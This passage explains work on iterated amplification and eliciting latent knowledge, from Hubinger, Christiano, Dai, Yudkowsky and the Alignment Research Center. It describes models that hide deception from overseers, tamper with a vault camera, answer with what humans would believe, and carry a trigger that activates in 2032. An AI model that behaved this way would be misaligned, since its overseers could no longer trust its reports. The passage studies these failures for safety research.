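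Ofer's worry about retraining is about reliability, and Hubinger thought earlier work had paid too little attention to a similar problem. He distinguishes outer alignment, which asks whether people would like a model that pursued its training objective, from inner alignment, which asks whether training produces such a model. If a model learns to copy its amplified self, outer alignment depends on whether the ideal tree of people, HCH, behaves well. Hubinger hoped it would, because developers can choose the people and influence what they do. But inner alignment could still fail, because a network could match the tree's answers throughout training and have different aims.

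He considers a version in which a person uses an earlier model to inspect the current one whenever the training target changes. This overseer is always at least as strong as anything the model has learned to copy. The model might still become stronger than its targets by finding a more compact way to do the same work, and Hubinger thinks it has to do so for training to be practical. Hiding deception may also be easier than detecting it. A possible solution is to check instead for a simpler property that rules out deception. For example, a model that chooses each output only by its closeness to a fixed standard, without regard to consequences, would have no reason to deceive anyone.

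Testing alone can't show that a system is safe. In the interview, Christiano imagines a system that behaves well except in one of every quadrillion decisions, when it tries to kill everyone. A million random tests would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding such a decision. He therefore separates situations where no single decision can do much harm from those where one can be catastrophic. When no single decision can do much harm, a good judge may be enough, because developers can keep retraining the system as it makes mistakes. An amplified judge would be most useful in these situations.

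Wei Dai was most concerned about philosophical competence. In a discussion of several approaches to alignment, he argued that AI will probably speed up technology more than philosophy. Engineers can push AI systems hard because experiments expose mistakes, but philosophers have no comparable check. He thought people should therefore work on metaphilosophy, here meaning the study of what makes philosophical reasoning good. Otherwise, people might be unable to tell whether an AI that seems to help with philosophy is leading them astray.

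Dai's correspondent expected AI systems to have roughly the same balance of abilities as people, because their training would resemble human development. On this view, a correctable AI could also help with metaphilosophy. Dai replied that nobody understands how humans acquired their philosophical ability, so relying on AI to acquire it the same way is risky. The correspondent accepted this as a strong argument.

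This matters for amplification because a tree of people reasons about values only as well as its members do. More time, whether a day or a million days, helps if people's views tend to improve as they think longer, but may make things worse if their views tend to drift. Dai's concern also overlaps with Christiano's original one, since Christiano suggested in the 2016 post that amplification might isolate the central philosophical difficulties of alignment.

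Yudkowsky wrote in 2018 that the approach couldn't produce an aligned, powerful AI unless people already had an aligned superintelligence. He thought a project would never start if it waited for enough computing power, would fail if it used weak AI systems to imitate people, and would kill everyone involved if it used a superintelligence to imitate them.

Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties Yudkowsky raised were real. He had the impression that Yudkowsky considered them about as hard as solving alignment from scratch, but didn't clearly understand why. He also expected other approaches to face the same problems. Yudkowsky's three outcomes follow most directly if the plan needs accurate imitations of people, but Christiano had come to rely on oversight and reliability instead.

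### Knowledge that amplification never produces

By 2020 Christiano had a more specific idea, that the hard part might involve inaccessible information. He called information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check will also report it correctly. All other information is inaccessible.

Suppose a model learns to predict what a woman called Alice will say next. It may do this by representing what she is thinking. People can check its predictions about her words but not claims about her thoughts, and the training doesn't make the model describe those thoughts.

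Developers could then ask the model about her thoughts and reward answers that are plausible and consistent with each other. They want a model that translates its representation of her thoughts into words, but they might get one that predicts which answer the developers would like best. This second policy may be simpler, because the model can use its existing ability to predict people and doesn't have to learn to describe thoughts. It would also score at least as well.

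Christiano connected this to his earlier work, where the gap between accessible and inaccessible knowledge corresponds to an obstruction. He expected that amplification would eventually fail to produce some knowledge, and so would never pass it on to the trained policy. He still considered iterated amplification the best concrete strategy to pursue, but he saw a significant chance that researchers would need completely different ideas. Other approaches faced the same problem, and he knew of none that made much progress on it.

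To show why it matters, he imagined a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. It would use up everything it didn't measure, such as customers' goodwill and the quality of its code. People who can optimise only what they can check would be at a similar disadvantage against AI systems that use all their knowledge. People also need to find out specifically whether a plan leaves them better off, while a dangerous AI needs only some long-term goal that it can measure.

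In the interview with Filan, Christiano gave the height of the Eiffel Tower as a simpler example of something a tree of questions can't produce. No amount of dividing the question will reveal it. Somebody has to go and look, or learn it from someone who has. A neural network picks up many such facts in training.

This also weakens the second advantage. The factor of 86,400 leaves out the training that gives a competing system its knowledge. If a competitor trains on ten trillion words, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 83 million days to read them all. Many people could share the reading, but they would also have to find the patterns that matter and explain them to each other.

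Christiano's proposed remedy, imitative generalization, uses training to produce a reference manual for people. Developers would judge each version by how well people predict the data when they trust it, and adjust the manual until those predictions improve. People could then use the knowledge gained in training without reading all the data themselves.

But he thought a manual made of text would be far too limited. A network might simulate the world with a billion numbers, and a manual that contained them all would be very hard to search for. People might not be able to use it anyway, because they could look up where every atom is and still not know where the people are.

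### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned this concern into a research problem. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. That sequence might involve replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, and the research problem is to make it report what it represents.

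An obvious method is to add a second output, the reporter, and train it to answer questions about scenes that people understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether the diamond is inside the vault. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

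The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers whenever people judge the scene correctly, so training on those scenes can't distinguish them. They differ when a plan fools people, which is when an honest answer matters most. Labeling mistakes make the problem worse because the human simulator reproduces them. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 scenes, it matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,950.

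Amplification could help by giving the people who label the scenes more time, more cameras and better assistants. The simulator would then predict what these better-informed people believe, and its answers would improve. But its answers could still mislead them about tampering they would miss even with help.

Some readers of Christiano's 2020 work had objected that there may be no single right answer about what Alice is thinking. Latent knowledge is a narrower target, because it concerns only straightforward questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is still there. This makes the problem clearer, but it is still not easy. The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. Christiano and colleagues had hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either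 make significant progress towards a solution or clearly understand why the problem was hard.

### Where the work stands in 2026

Other researchers now test related methods on language models. *MechELK* (2026) looks for knowledge in a model's internal activity and reports finding it in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to reveal what the first leaves out. These methods could help catch models that hide things. But researchers can only count a case as a success if they know the right answer, so such scores can't show that a method works where even well-equipped people would be fooled.

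*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an approach closer to amplification. Developers train a model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, and tell it which level applies. When they later use the model, they ask it to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model extending the pattern beyond any evaluator used in training. The model might instead learn to predict what very well-informed people would believe, rather than what is true.

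The Alignment Research Center has moved towards the mathematics of explaining neural networks. One of its aims is to estimate how likely a model is to do something catastrophic when the chance is too small to show up in tests. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

Suppose a model does harm only if a scrambled 40-digit binary code computed from its input matches one particular value. Looking for an input that triggers the harm may be hopeless, but someone who understands the mechanism can treat the code as random and estimate the chance of harm at 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

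In *Competing with sampling* (November 2025), Eric Neyman wrote that the Center's theoretical work was advancing faster than at any time since he first interned there in 2022. He credited a more specific goal, to understand a network's outputs better than is possible by running it on random inputs. Hilton reports methods that compete with random sampling on several mathematical problems and a public contest to improve the Center's estimates for simple networks with random weights.

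These networks are still very far from current AI systems. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that the researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, while language models have billions. An estimate may not require full understanding, but the gap suggests how much work remains. In *Returning to ARC*, the Center's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" and plans to spend six months mainly on finding such explanations and using them to detect and correct misalignment.

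According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, success would let developers describe the algorithms inside a model as it trains, flag deception and reward hacking, and train against both with "manageable" overhead. This is a looser standard than Christiano's in 2017, when he wanted the share spent on alignment to fall towards zero.

The same overview lists "something to align to" among the plan's ingredients. This is a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, by how good they are. The function doesn't have to be fast or practical. An amplified policy acting as a judge could serve as this function, so even if the Center learns to explain what a network is doing, it may still need a solution to the problem Christiano posed in 2016.
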